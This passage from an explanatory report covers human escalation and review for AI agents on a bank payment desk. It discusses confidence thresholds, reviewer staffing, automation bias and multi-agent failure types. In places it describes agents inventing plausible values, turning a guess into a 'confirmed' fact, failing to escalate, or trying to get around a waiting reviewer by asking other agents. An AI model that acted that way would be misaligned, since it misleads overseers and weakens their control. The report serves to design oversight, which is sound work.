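An agent could also escalate before it finishes a task. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) proposes Bayesian self-escalation, in which a small model that is unlikely to succeed hands its task to a stronger model. A bank could use the same rule to decide when an agent should hand a task to a person.

The method starts from the small model's usual success rate and updates it as the model writes:

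new odds of success = old odds × (probability of the new evidence if the task will succeed / its probability if the task will fail)

One method estimates a model's chance of success from how uncertain it is about each next piece of text. Suppose the model succeeds on 60% of tasks, so the odds of success are 1.5 to 1. If its uncertainty then reaches a level that is twice as common in failures as in successes, the odds fall to 0.75 to 1, a probability of about 43%. When the probability falls below a threshold, the model stops and hands the task to a human.

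Shaikh's threshold at the end of the task is q − γ/L, where q is the probability that the helper is right, γ is the cost of escalation and L is the cost of an error. If the helper is always right, this is the same rule as in *Act or Escalate?*. Earlier in the task, the best threshold also depends on how much work remains and how much the next steps are likely to reveal.

In a simulation of 40,000 tasks, the method was 96.0% accurate and escalated 40% of the tasks. A simpler rule, which escalated at the first strong sign of doubt, was 91.0% accurate at about the same cost. Shaikh built the simulation on the theory's own assumptions, so these figures don't show how real models behave.

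The simulation most useful to a bank added failures that looked like successes. When 30% of failures did, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. Escalations also fell, from 47% of tasks to 37%, although the small model needed as much help as before. A drop in escalations on the payment desk could therefore be a sign that failures are going undetected.

The only test with real models used 257 short programming tasks. The small model solved 62.3% alone and the larger one 80.9%. With escalation during the task, they solved 74.7% together and wrote slightly less text than the small model did alone. When escalation came after the small model had finished, they solved 75.0% but wrote 41% more text than the small model alone. This comparison counts text from both models equally, although a larger model normally costs more to run.

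The test covered one pair of models, one benchmark and one run. It used a single fixed threshold, so it didn't cover the part of the theory in which the threshold changes as the task goes on.

An agent's confidence partway through a long task may be a poor guide to whether it should escalate. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on web research and expert questions. Stated confidence predicted success well at the end, with an AUROC of 0.85, but no measure exceeded 0.60 at the halfway point. Agents often gave up one line of search and tried another, so low confidence halfway through didn't mean that they would fail. Restarting after a doubtful final answer worked better than interrupting the agent partway through.

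Confidence was more informative midway through tasks in which the agent changed files or settings. On 89 command-line tasks, three models scored 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point. Li and colleagues suggest that earlier actions limit what the agent can do next, so low confidence early in a task has more bearing on the outcome.

Training may improve an agent's early warnings of failure. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) describes rewarding a small model when its confidence at each step matched the final outcome. In a simulated household, this cut the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model learned to recognise tasks it would fail, but it was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

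In payment repair, the lookup agent only reads data, so there is little reason to interrupt it, but the repair agent changes the payment record. It therefore makes sense to test confidence after the agents have settled on a country and before the repair agent writes it into the payment.

### A separate predictor of errors

The bank can also leave the estimate to a separate program. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built one for content moderation, where models decide whether posts and videos break a platform's rules. The predictor is a simple statistical formula, which the researchers fitted to cases with known answers. From each output, it estimates the probability that the model is right, using three kinds of evidence:

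- the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers;
- the confidence the model stated in words or numbers;
- whether the model reported that it lacked evidence or that the rules didn't cover the case.

On a set of English texts, the predictor achieved an AUROC of 0.93 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.84 for the best simple measure. It also sent 148 cases to people instead of 331. The results for videos in 12 languages were mixed, and for some models the predictor saved nothing.

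The reported dollar savings are too high. For GPT-4o-mini, Bachar and colleagues give a total cost of $38, compared with $127 if the platform trusted every output. But the $127 covers 150 errors, and they put the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error, so the 148 reviews alone would cost about $80. Their formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice, because it leaves out the error's cost and then also subtracts it. The predictor did sort cases better, but the dollar figures can't show whether it would pay for itself.

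The test has other limits. It covered only moderation, used models that are now old, and assumed that all errors are equally serious. The predictor for texts also needed about 3,500 training cases with known answers.

For the payment desk, a separate predictor still looks more practical than self-escalation. It can run after the lookup and before the repair, and the bank can adjust it without retraining the agents. Self-escalation needs access to the model's probabilities as it writes, which many commercial services don't provide. Its main benefit is saving computation, which matters less when a review costs $5. Neither method helps with errors that look exactly like correct work.

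### What the threshold saves on the desk

Suppose the invented desk has no checking agent and handles three groups of payments. Together they contain the 490 daily errors calculated earlier.

| Probability of being right | Payments per day | Errors if the agents act | Cost of acting | Cost of reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 8,000 | 40 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| 90% | 1,500 | 150 | $37,500 | $7,500 |
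| 40% | 500 | 300 | $75,000 | $2,500 |
| All payments | 10,000 | 490 | $122,500 | $50,000 |

With a threshold of 98%, the agents act on the first group and escalate the other two. The daily cost is

$10,000 + $7,500 + $2,500 = $20,000

This is $102,500 less than acting on everything and $30,000 less than reviewing everything. The desk still makes 40 errors a day, because finding them would cost more than leaving them uncorrected. The calculation assumes that reviewers correct every error and have time for 2,000 cases a day, which real staff may not manage.

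If the agents overestimate their chances of being right by nine points, they rate the 90% group at 99% and act on it, which costs $37,500 instead of $7,500. The total cost rises to $50,000, the same as reviewing every payment, but with 190 errors a day instead of none.

Underconfidence can be just as expensive. If the agents underestimate their chances of being right by two percentage points, they rate the first group at 97.5% and escalate everything, again for $50,000. Overconfidence of less than eight points would cost nothing in this example, but only because the three groups have such different chances. On a real desk, some payments would fall close to the threshold, so smaller errors would matter.

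The bank needs only a rough estimate of what an error costs. If a review costs $5, the best choice for each group is the same for any error cost between $50 and $1,000. Above $1,000, even the first group should go to a person, so the bank could use a higher threshold for larger payments.

Mandatory escalation adds its own cost. If 200 payments in the first group exceeded the amount limit, reviewing them would cost $1,000 and prevent one $250 error on average, raising the daily total by $750 to $20,750. The extra cost is worthwhile if an error on one of these payments would cost much more than $250.

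### What the agent sends and what it does while it waits

A message such as "Low confidence, please review" leaves the reviewer to start from the beginning. For a payment to "York", a useful message could contain the following:

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Choose the supplier's country |
| Reason for escalation | The estimated probability of being right is 55%, below the threshold of 98% |
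| Possible answers | United Kingdom or Australia |
| Evidence | The payment message, the invoice and the mapping results |
| What is missing | A postcode or an earlier payment to this supplier |
| Actions so far | Two searches and no change to the record |
| Deadline | 3 pm, after which the case goes to the duty manager |

If an agent escalates because a mandatory rule requires it, its message should state the rule instead of a probability. Otherwise, a reviewer who sees "99% confident" may approve a payment above $1 million without asking why the agent escalated it.

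The reason for escalating also determines who should get the case. Bachar and colleagues distinguish missing evidence from gaps in the rules. If a postcode is missing, the case should go to someone who can contact the customer. If the bank has no rule for a disputed territory, the case should also go to the people who write the rules, or the same question will come up with the next similar payment.

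In Shaikh's method, the small model hands over its partial reasoning, the tools it used, their results and the evidence. A person needs less at first, and a long message takes more time to read. If that doubled the cost of a review to $10, the escalation threshold would fall to 96%. The agent should send a short summary with links to the original documents and the full trace.

While the agent waits, the payment stays on hold and the agent can work on others. Four rules prevent the pause from becoming a way around the reviewer:

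1. The agent can't change or release the payment, and any permission it held for the repair expires.
2. It doesn't pass the question to other agents until one of them gives a confident answer.
3. If nobody replies by the deadline, the case goes to another person. Silence never counts as approval.
4. If new information arrives, such as an email from the customer, the agent adds it to the case and alerts the reviewer.

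After the reviewer decides, the agent needs a new permission for the repair. It must also check whether anything changed during the wait, such as the sanctions lists or the customer's balance. If the reviewer chose a different country from the one the agents proposed, the payment must go through sanctions screening again before anyone releases it.

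## Organising the human review of escalated cases

The savings calculated for the invented payment-repair desk assume that reviewers keep up with 2,000 cases a day and never make a mistake. Real reviewers fall behind and sometimes approve a wrong payment because the agent's proposal looks reasonable. A bank has to allow for both when it decides who reviews what and how many reviewers it needs.

### Who should receive which case

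On the invented desk, the reason for an escalation could determine the recipient as follows:

| Reason for escalation | Recipient | What this person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous address | Payments clerk | Ask the customer which York is meant |
| Amount above $1 million | Manager with authority for that amount | Commit the bank to the payment |
| Name close to one on a sanctions list | Sanctions specialist | Compare dates of birth and identity documents |
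| Signs of pressure on a customer | Staff trained to help vulnerable customers | Speak to the customer alone |
| First payment to a new account | Fraud team | Call the customer on a number the bank already holds |

Each recipient has information or authority that the agents lack. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's context did. Staff at LendingClub verify some borrowers, chosen at random, and *Second Opinions* found that the staff's changes to interest rates helped predict defaults beyond what the algorithm had predicted. A clerk who sees only the invoice the agent has already read is less likely to add anything.

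The routes should also be few and clear. In *Rise of AI managers* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2025), the British bank Lloyds says its staff sent customers' emails to the right place 43% of the time, while the figure for a new AI tool was 93%. Before building the tool, the bank cut more than 70 overlapping categories of complaint to 18, so part of the gain may come from the simpler categories.

A reviewer who changes a payment becomes its maker. Under the maker-checker rule, someone else then has to approve it.

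### Knight Capital's 97 emails

On 1 August 2012, a software fault at the American broker Knight Capital led to losses of more than $460 million, even though Knight's own systems had reported the fault before trading began. These systems were ordinary programs, not AI agents, but any network that sends warnings to people can fail in the same way. The facts come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

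In the days before, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the installation. That server still had old code called Power Peg, which no longer registered when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders to the market.

From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails to a group of employees, with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, so nobody fixed the fault before the market opened at 9:30. After the opening, 212 customer orders set off more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

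Knight's senior staff saw the positions grow, but their monitoring tool relied on people watching it, didn't display the limits and fell behind in heavy trading. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the problem worse.

The SEC concluded that the firm could have prevented the events if its monitoring procedures had covered these emails. That is easier to see in hindsight, because a reader would still have needed to know what "Power Peg disabled" meant. Even so, a message to people who have no duty to read it is not an escalation. On the payment desk, each queue needs a named person on duty who confirms receipt and has the authority to stop the agents. Written instructions should specify when to use that authority.

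### Approval, supervision and sampling

With approval before action, the bank holds a payment until a person approves it. This is the safest arrangement for payments the bank can't recover, but every case takes staff time and delays a customer.

When supervision takes place during the action, the agents keep working while a person watches the flow and can halt it. Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues at Deloitte recommend this "human-on-the-loop" model for networks of agents, because a person at every step could cancel the efficiency gain. They also warn of rubber-stamping, especially in high-volume work. Supervision limits the damage only if the person can react fast enough. If the desk's agents send 8,000 payments evenly over eight hours and a supervisor takes 15 minutes to notice a fault, 250 payments go out in that time.

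Sampling payments afterwards can find errors that the agents didn't recognise. On the desk, about 40 of the 8,000 payments a day that no person sees are wrong. Checking a random sample of 100 a day would take five hours at three minutes each, and the bank would expect about 10 errors in the sample over 20 working days. If the agents' error rate doubled, it would expect about 20, so a month of sampling could reveal the change.

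The sample of payments that staff check has to be random, because checking only those that look suspicious reveals little about errors that look like correct work. One consultant quoted in American Banker's *Digital workers are coming. Managing them is a new challenge* recommends that managers sample agents' output regularly and monitor it almost daily.

A desk of this size needs all three arrangements: people approve the 2,000 escalated payments, supervise the whole flow, and sample the other 8,000.

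### How often people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount contrary information. Its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *From Text to Trust* (2025) measures both overreliance, the share of an AI model's wrong answers that a person agrees with, and underreliance, the share of its right answers that a person rejects.

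Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grading error if they believed an AI system had made it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports more encouraging results for court reviewers checking default judgments, which are rulings against people who didn't respond to a lawsuit. The reviewers relied on some of the AI system's wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones.

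Results from finance are mixed too. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a study with a large European savings bank in which some customers received investment advice from an AI system and others from a banker who had the final say over the AI's advice. The bankers' involvement did not lower the quality of the advice, and it made customers more likely to follow it. This suggests that the bankers did not make the advice worse by overriding the system needlessly, but it does not show that they caught its mistakes.

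In a larger experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether people would correct a biased system. They recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each participant chose 12 times between two applicants for a loan or a job. Some decided alone, and the others received recommendations from one of two AI systems. One system used gender and nationality and the other didn't, and the researchers told participants which one they had. The bankers' pay depended on how much one of their chosen borrowers repaid.

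Participants were equally likely to follow either system. In a conference summary, Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the advice 55% of the time. This is only slightly more often than if they had ignored it, because with two applicants they would still have agreed with it about half the time. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that participants had "largely ignored" the advice, and the EU Policy Lab (2025) later concluded that human oversight alone was not enough to prevent discrimination. Both statements can be true, because reviewers who ignore the advice can still follow their own prejudices.

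People also make mistakes when no machine has misled them. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), participants acting as financial advisers endorsed high-risk fraudulent investments 13.3% of the time, before anyone pressured them. The AI models almost never did. This is a reason not to assume that a person's answer is right, although it doesn't measure how well people review an agent's work.

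Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which people have less reason to stay attentive as the AI improves, so a person and a better AI can together produce worse results. On the invented desk, a person can review about 96 payments a day. If all of them came from the group the agents get right 99.5% of the time, the reviewer would see about one error every two days. Of the 2,000 escalated payments, 22.5% are wrong, so a reviewer working on those would see about 22 errors a day and have more reason to stay alert.

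Managers can also encourage overreliance. In an experiment reported in TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice*, managers wanted staff to follow an AI system's advice even when it was poor. A bank should therefore not reward reviewers for agreeing with the agents. It can measure reviewers' accuracy by adding past payments with known errors to the queue, provided the system can't release those payments again. If a reviewer misses 20 of 100 such errors, their true miss rate is probably between 13% and 29%.

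### Deciding before seeing the agent's answer

One remedy for overreliance is to have reviewers reach their own decision before seeing the agent's, which researchers call cognitive forcing. For example, the reviewer reads the payment message and the invoice, chooses a country, and then sees the agent's choice.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that in earlier tests of single decisions, cognitive forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But three versions of it failed in a study in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The technique is promising for a country lookup, which is a single decision with a definite answer, though none of these tests involved payments.

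Explanations have a weaker record. Across five studies with 731 participants, they reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. A link to the invoice line with the postcode meets that condition, but a page of reasoning probably doesn't. In *From Text to Trust*, analyses written by a language model made no significant difference to accuracy or overreliance. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) found that an agent's coherent explanation of why it had departed from a fraud classifier created misplaced confidence.

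A field experiment on loan applications gives a reason to show the explanation anyway. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) varied how much information human evaluators received and whether they could see the algorithm's rationale. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that the gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected the algorithm. Too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse. Seeing the rationale hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed, but it helped them disagree in the right cases.

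The rationale helped because it sometimes contradicted itself. On the payment desk, an agent might propose Australia although its own evidence includes a British postcode. A reviewer who sees only "Australia" can't notice the contradiction. Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, also found that evaluators at an Asian microloan company made better decisions when they had both extensive information and the machine's explanations. The two studies share two researchers, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

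These findings suggest an order for the reviewer's screen:

1. The original documents and the question, with no answer from the agent.
2. A field in which the reviewer records a decision.
3. The agent's answer, with the evidence for and against each country.
4. A final decision, with a reason if it differs from the first.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes balanced evidence, used in the third step, as an alternative to recommending a single answer. The bank should store both of the reviewer's decisions so it can check how often reviewers switch from a right answer to the agent's wrong one. If they do so often, the screen is causing overreliance.

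### Correct work sent back at BNY

BNY's payments team encountered underreliance. According to Microsoft, the team noticed that reviewers were sending back some of the digital employee's correct work because they had kept habits from the old process. The team responded as it would with a new hire, using coaching, recalibration and retraining. Microsoft doesn't report how many cases the reviewers sent back or whether the team retrained the reviewers, the agents or both.

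The managers of BNY's digital employees have a live dashboard of volumes, cycle times, missed transactions and approval outcomes. The number of returned cases rises both when agents make more mistakes and when reviewers reject more correct work, so managers can't tell the two apart from approval outcomes alone. Someone has to re-examine a sample of the returned cases, because retraining the agents to satisfy the reviewers would be a mistake if the reviewers were wrong.

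On the invented desk, 1,550 of the 2,000 escalated payments are correct as the agents propose them. If reviewers sent back 10% of these, 155 payments would need another review, which would cost $775 a day. One undetected error costs $250, as much as 50 needless reviews. A target for reducing returns could therefore cost more than it saves if it also led reviewers to approve more errors.

### How many reviewers the desk needs

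At three minutes each, 2,000 reviews take 100 hours a day. Suppose each person has six hours a day for reviews, after breaks, meetings and other work, and is busy with cases for 80% of that time (the utilisation). That makes 4.8 hours of actual review:

100 / (6 × 0.8) = 20.8, or 21 people

This covers only the first review. If reviewers corrected all 450 wrong payments, approving the corrections would take up to 22.5 more hours, which would require about five more people. The costs below exclude this extra work.

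The unused 20% of reviewers' time keeps the queue short, though a manager might see it as waste. Cases arrive unevenly, and reviewers can't save idle time from a quiet hour for the next rush, so only spare capacity after the rush can clear the backlog. At 98% utilisation, reviewers have a tenth of the spare capacity they have at 80%.

For one reviewer, with cases that arrive at random and vary randomly in length, the standard queueing formula is

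average wait = average review time × u / (1 − u)

where u is the utilisation. With three-minute reviews, the wait is 12 minutes at 80%, 27 minutes at 90% and 147 minutes at 98%. As u approaches 1, the divisor approaches zero and the wait grows without limit.

Reviewers who share a queue do much better, because the next free person takes the next case. On the same assumptions, the desk's 2,000 cases would wait as follows:

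| Reviewers in one shared queue | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 79% | 10 seconds |
| 19 | 88% | 37 seconds |
| 18 | 93% | 1.5 minutes |
| 17 | 98% | 8 minutes |
| 16 | Above 100% | The backlog grows by 80 cases a day |

If each of the 21 people had a separate queue, the average wait would be about 12 minutes instead of 10 seconds. Longer waits are a drawback of sending cases to specialists, and the bank can reduce them by training most clerks to handle several kinds of case.

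The table assumes that cases arrive at a steady rate over the day. If 500 cases arrived in the hour before a payment deadline, 21 people could review only 420, and at least 80 would still be waiting at the deadline. The bank should plan staffing for the busiest hour as well as for the daily total.

### The threshold when reviewers miss errors

Of the 2,000 escalated payments, 450 are wrong. If reviewers miss 20% of these, 90 errors pass:

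450 × 0.20 × $250 = $22,500

The desk's daily cost rises from $20,000 to $42,500, and the number of wrong payments sent rises from 40 to 130. Escalation still saves $80,000 a day compared with letting the agents act on everything.

The threshold formula from DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju has no place for such mistakes, because they treat the human's preference as the correct answer. Let m be the miss rate, the probability that a reviewer approves a wrong payment. As before, p is the agent's probability of being right, c_l the cost of a review and c_w the cost of an error. The average costs are now:

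- Acting: (1 − p) × c_w
- Escalating: c_l + (1 − p) × m × c_w

Escalation is cheaper when

c_l < (1 − p) × (1 − m) × c_w

which gives the corrected rule for escalation:

p < 1 − c_l / ((1 − m) × c_w)

For the desk, the threshold is 1 − 5 / (0.8 × 250), or 97.5% instead of 98%. It falls because a review that catches fewer errors is worth less. The desk's three groups of payments are far enough apart that the same 2,000 payments still go to human reviewers.

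Reviewers can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. If they do this with probability f, and such an error costs the same as any other, the rule becomes

p < (1 − m − c_l / c_w) / (1 − m + f)

If reviewers spoil 1% of correct payments, the threshold drops to 96.3%. Shaikh's end-of-task rule is the special case in which the helper is right with the same probability q whether the first agent was right or wrong, so m and f both equal 1 − q.

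Lowering the miss rate saves far more than adjusting the threshold. Each percentage point cut from the miss rate saves the desk $1,125 a day. Suppose that having reviewers decide before they see the agent's answer adds a minute to each review. The reviews would then cost $3,333 more a day and require 28 people instead of 21, but the change would pay for itself if it cut the miss rate from 20% to below about 17%.

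A second review is worthwhile for some payments. In the group that the agents get right only 40% of the time, the first reviewers miss 60 errors a day. Reviewing all 500 payments again costs $2,500. If the second reviewers also catch 80% of the remaining errors, they prevent 48 errors, worth $12,000. In the group with 90% accuracy, a second review costs $7,500 and prevents errors worth only $6,000. Both results assume that the second reviewer doesn't see the first reviewer's decision and doesn't tend to miss the same errors.

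### What BMO's human-to-agent ratio can show

The Canadian bank BMO tracks a "human-to-agent ratio", which Mousavizadeh and Ayles describe as the number of agents each employee uses. Kristin Milchanowski, the bank's chief AI and data officer, said the measure "doesn't allow any of us to hide anymore". It can show which employees and departments delegate work to agents.

The ratio of agents to reviewers can't show how many agents a person can supervise, because agents create very different amounts of work. In an invented example, each reviewer on a desk has time for 96 cases a day. That is enough for 24 agents that each escalate four cases a day, but one agent that escalates 400 needs more than four reviewers. The desk has five agents and 21 reviewers, so its ratio would look low even though the reviewers have plenty of work.

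A high ratio of agents to people can mean that the agents are reliable, that they fail to escalate or that nobody checks them properly. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of programmers who use several AI agents at once, separately measured how many agents they ran and how many they felt comfortable supervising. The second figure reflects only the programmers' own sense of comfort, so a bank would also need to know how many errors people missed.

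According to WEDC, Wisconsin's economic development agency, each agent at BMO has a digital report card that records who made it, its purpose, its performance and whether that performance declines over time. The bank could use these records, together with the number of escalations, the minutes per review and the reviewers' miss rate, to set a limit on how many agents one person supervises.

American Banker describes a hypothetical manager who once oversaw 300 people and now oversees 30 people and 200 agents. At the hypothetical desk's pace of 96 cases per person per day, those 30 people could review 2,880 cases a day, or about 14 per agent, if they did no other work.

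## Errors that arise when agents work on the same case

Several agents may work on a payment before a reviewer sees it. Even if each does its own job reasonably well, the result can be wrong because one left out a fact or mistook another's guess for a finding. Tests of each agent alone can miss such errors.

### How researchers sorted 1,642 traces

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 failure types that many later studies use. One of the lead researchers works at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, but the team studied tasks in programming, mathematics and general assistance, not banking.

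The traces came from seven frameworks, which are ready-made software for building agent networks: ChatDev, MetaGPT, HyperAgent, AppWorld, AG2, Magentic-One and OpenManus. In ChatDev, agents play the staff of a small software company, from chief executive to programmer. The models came from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families.

Human experts read 150 traces without a fixed list of errors, noted what went wrong and grouped their notes into types. Some of them then labelled the same traces separately and refined the definitions until they largely agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

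OpenAI's o1 model then labelled all 1,642 traces. In a comparison with the experts' labels, it found 77% of the failures they had marked, and they had marked 83% of the failures it reported. The shares below are therefore estimates.

| Group | Failure type | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Disobeying the task | An agent breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role | An agent does another agent's job | 1.5% |
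| | Step repetition | Agents redo finished work | 15.7% |
| | Lost history | An agent loses recent messages and returns to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| | Missed stopping point | Agents carry on after they should have stopped | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Conversation reset | Agents start again for no reason | 2.2% |
| | No request for clarification | An agent proceeds although something is unclear | 6.8% |
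| | Derailment | Agents drift away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withheld information | An agent doesn't pass on something another needs | 0.85% |
| | Ignored input | An agent disregards what another told it | 1.9% |
| | Mismatch of reasoning and action | An agent does something other than what it reasoned | 13.2% |
| Verification (24%) | Premature ending | Agents stop before the task is complete | 6.2% |
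| | Missing or incomplete check | Agents check too little or nothing | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect check | Agents check the result but reach the wrong verdict | 9.1% |

These are shares of all labelled failures, and one trace can contain several. They don't show how often a network fails.

Each group of failures has equivalents in a bank. For example, a bank may tell a credit-assessment agent to use income after tax, but the agent uses income before tax, which makes the applicant's debts look more affordable. This counts as a system-design failure in the list, even though the instruction was clear.

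Misalignment could occur in a money-laundering investigation if one agent discovers that two companies have the same director but leaves this out of its summary, and the writing agent then describes the companies as unrelated.

Verification on the payment desk would fail if an agent checked that the country code exists but not that it fits the invoice. Cemri and colleagues give a similar example from ChatDev, where agents checked that a chess program compiled but not that it followed the rules of chess.

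### How far the percentages apply to current networks

An earlier version of the study gave 42%, 37% and 21% for the three groups. Later papers still repeat those figures, including *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026). The order of the groups is the same in both versions, but a share changed by five points between revisions, so the figures can't support fine comparisons.

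The models in the original study are also old by now. The closest thing to a repetition in 2026 is *Ask Your Advisor*, which applied the same 14 types to failed runs of agents that could consult a stronger model. The most common errors were ignored input and incorrect checks. Ignored input was only 1.9% of failures in the original study, but agents that receive a lot of advice have more chances to ignore it. They ignored it much less often on customer-service tasks than on software repairs. Because these agents were set up differently, the results don't update the original percentages.

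Some of the failures also depend on how the network stores messages. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that step repetition, lost history and conversation resets don't arise when each agent keeps its own record of the work. Those three types make up 20.7% of the failures in the table. A bank whose agents keep separate records may see fewer of these failures, though its agents can still send a payment back and forth.

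The list leaves out much of what goes wrong when engineers build and maintain a network. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared it with failures recorded on GitHub and found that 63% belonged to types with no counterpart among the list's 14. The researchers examined 50 of the failures individually and judged that 39 didn't fit the list. They found that the older list makes finer distinctions about coordination, so it remains useful for errors between agents.

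Two agents can also cause failures by changing the same data at the same time. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) searched 600 of the study's traces for one form of this failure and found none. The traces record conversations and tool calls, not changes to shared data, so this result is not evidence that agents can safely draw on the same credit line.

A bank can start with the 14 types and add its own. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes AdaMAST, a method that derives a list of types from one system's traces, with separate entries for the system, the agents' roles and the subject matter. On the payment desk, a subject-matter entry might be a country code that contradicts the postcode.

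### Six risks inside one organisation

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, approach the problem from the side of risk management. By "governed" they mean that one organisation controls how all the agents are set up and used, as a bank does with its own network. Their report for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, names six ways in which such a network can fail even if each agent seems safe:

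- **Cascading failures:** one agent makes an unexpected mistake, and the others build on it.
- **Communication failures:** agents misread one another, lose information or talk in circles.
- **Monoculture collapse:** agents built on similar models fail on the same cases.
- **Conformity bias:** agents reinforce an error because others seem to agree with it.
- **Deficient theory of mind:** an agent makes wrong assumptions about what another knows or will do.
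- **Mixed motives:** agents with different targets work against each other, for instance over a limited budget.

Unlike Cemri and colleagues, they don't estimate how common each failure is. They wrote in July 2025 that few failures had been publicly reported because organisations worry about their reputation, and that they hadn't yet seen a spectacular public failure of a network in use.

More cases have since become public. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 documented incidents with agents in live use. They involve runaway loops, endless retries and overspending on tokens, so the catalogue can't show how often a bank's agents lose a fact or send a wrong payment. A bank that reverses a wrong payment may have no reason to publish what caused it. The events at Knight Capital are known in detail because a regulator investigated them, but the programs there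 weren't AI agents.

### A fact that disappears in a handoff

Suppose an invoice gives the supplier's address as "Mill Lane, York" with a British postcode. To explain why the payment stopped, the intake agent writes "Country missing, town: York". This summary is correct, but it omits the postcode, which would have identified the country. The lookup agent then searches for York with no sign that the invoice included a postcode.

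Cemri and colleagues found a similar failure in AppWorld. A supervising agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had read that the username had to be a phone number, but it didn't tell the supervisor, and the supervisor didn't ask why the login failed. The task failed after several attempts.

Small losses add up over several handoffs. If agents pass on 95% of the relevant facts each time, the share that remains after four handoffs is

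0.95^4 = 0.815, or about 81%

About 16 of the 20 facts in the original documents reach the last agent. If that agent's decision depends on three particular facts, and each is lost or kept independently, all three arrive in 54% of cases (0.815^3). For 95% of the facts to reach the last agent, each handoff would have to preserve 98.7% of the facts it receives.

The calculation assumes a 5% loss, which is much higher than the rate of one faulty handoff in a thousand assumed earlier for the invented desk. It also assumes that each agent sees only the previous agent's message. If agents can open the invoice, they can still find a fact that a summary left out.

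When information is lost between agents, a fact appears in an early document or message but not in a later one. *MANTA* (2026) describes a program that searches traces for such gaps, including evidence that never reached the agent writing the answer and important content lost when the system shortened a message. A match indicates a risk of error, but the answer may still be right.

Reid and colleagues point out that a communication failure may leave no trace in the messages because one agent never contacted another. The 0.85% figure for withheld information could therefore be too low. A search for lost facts has to include the original documents as well as the agents' messages.

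The fix is to make certain fields compulsory. On the desk, ordinary software could refuse a handoff that lacks the full address, the postcode, the supplier's account number or links to the documents. *Maat* (2026) proposes similar software checks, including one that names and other details stay the same from one handoff to the next. It matches these checks conceptually to some of the 14 failure types but does not claim to prove that they prevent those failures.

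Compulsory fields can introduce false information. Albayaydh and colleagues cite tests in which models that lacked a required detail tended to invent a plausible value instead of asking for it. The form should therefore accept "unknown" as an answer, and payments with that answer should follow the route for unclear cases.

### A guess that turns into a fact

A guess can gain credibility as agents pass it on:

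1. The lookup agent finds a York in Britain and another in Western Australia. It considers Australia slightly more likely, at 55%, and enters "AU".
2. The screening agent treats the entry as the supplier's country and reports "No match, Australia".
3. The repair agent finds Australia in two places and describes the country as confirmed.
4. The submission agent puts forward a payment with a confirmed country.

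The second mention of Australia came from the first, so nobody has added any evidence, and the probability that the supplier is in Australia is still 55%.

Reid and colleagues illustrate such a cascade with an invented manufacturer. A forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a chart as 105K. A purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. The planning agent receives both the forecast and confirmation that the materials are coming. The order looks like further evidence of high demand, although it only repeats the original mistake.

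A milder version occurred in a real test reported in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). In one case, agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability, and the later agents committed to a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that the same effect arises in military systems, with an error gaining authority each time an agent relays it. One case and one warning make the mechanism plausible but don't show how common it is.

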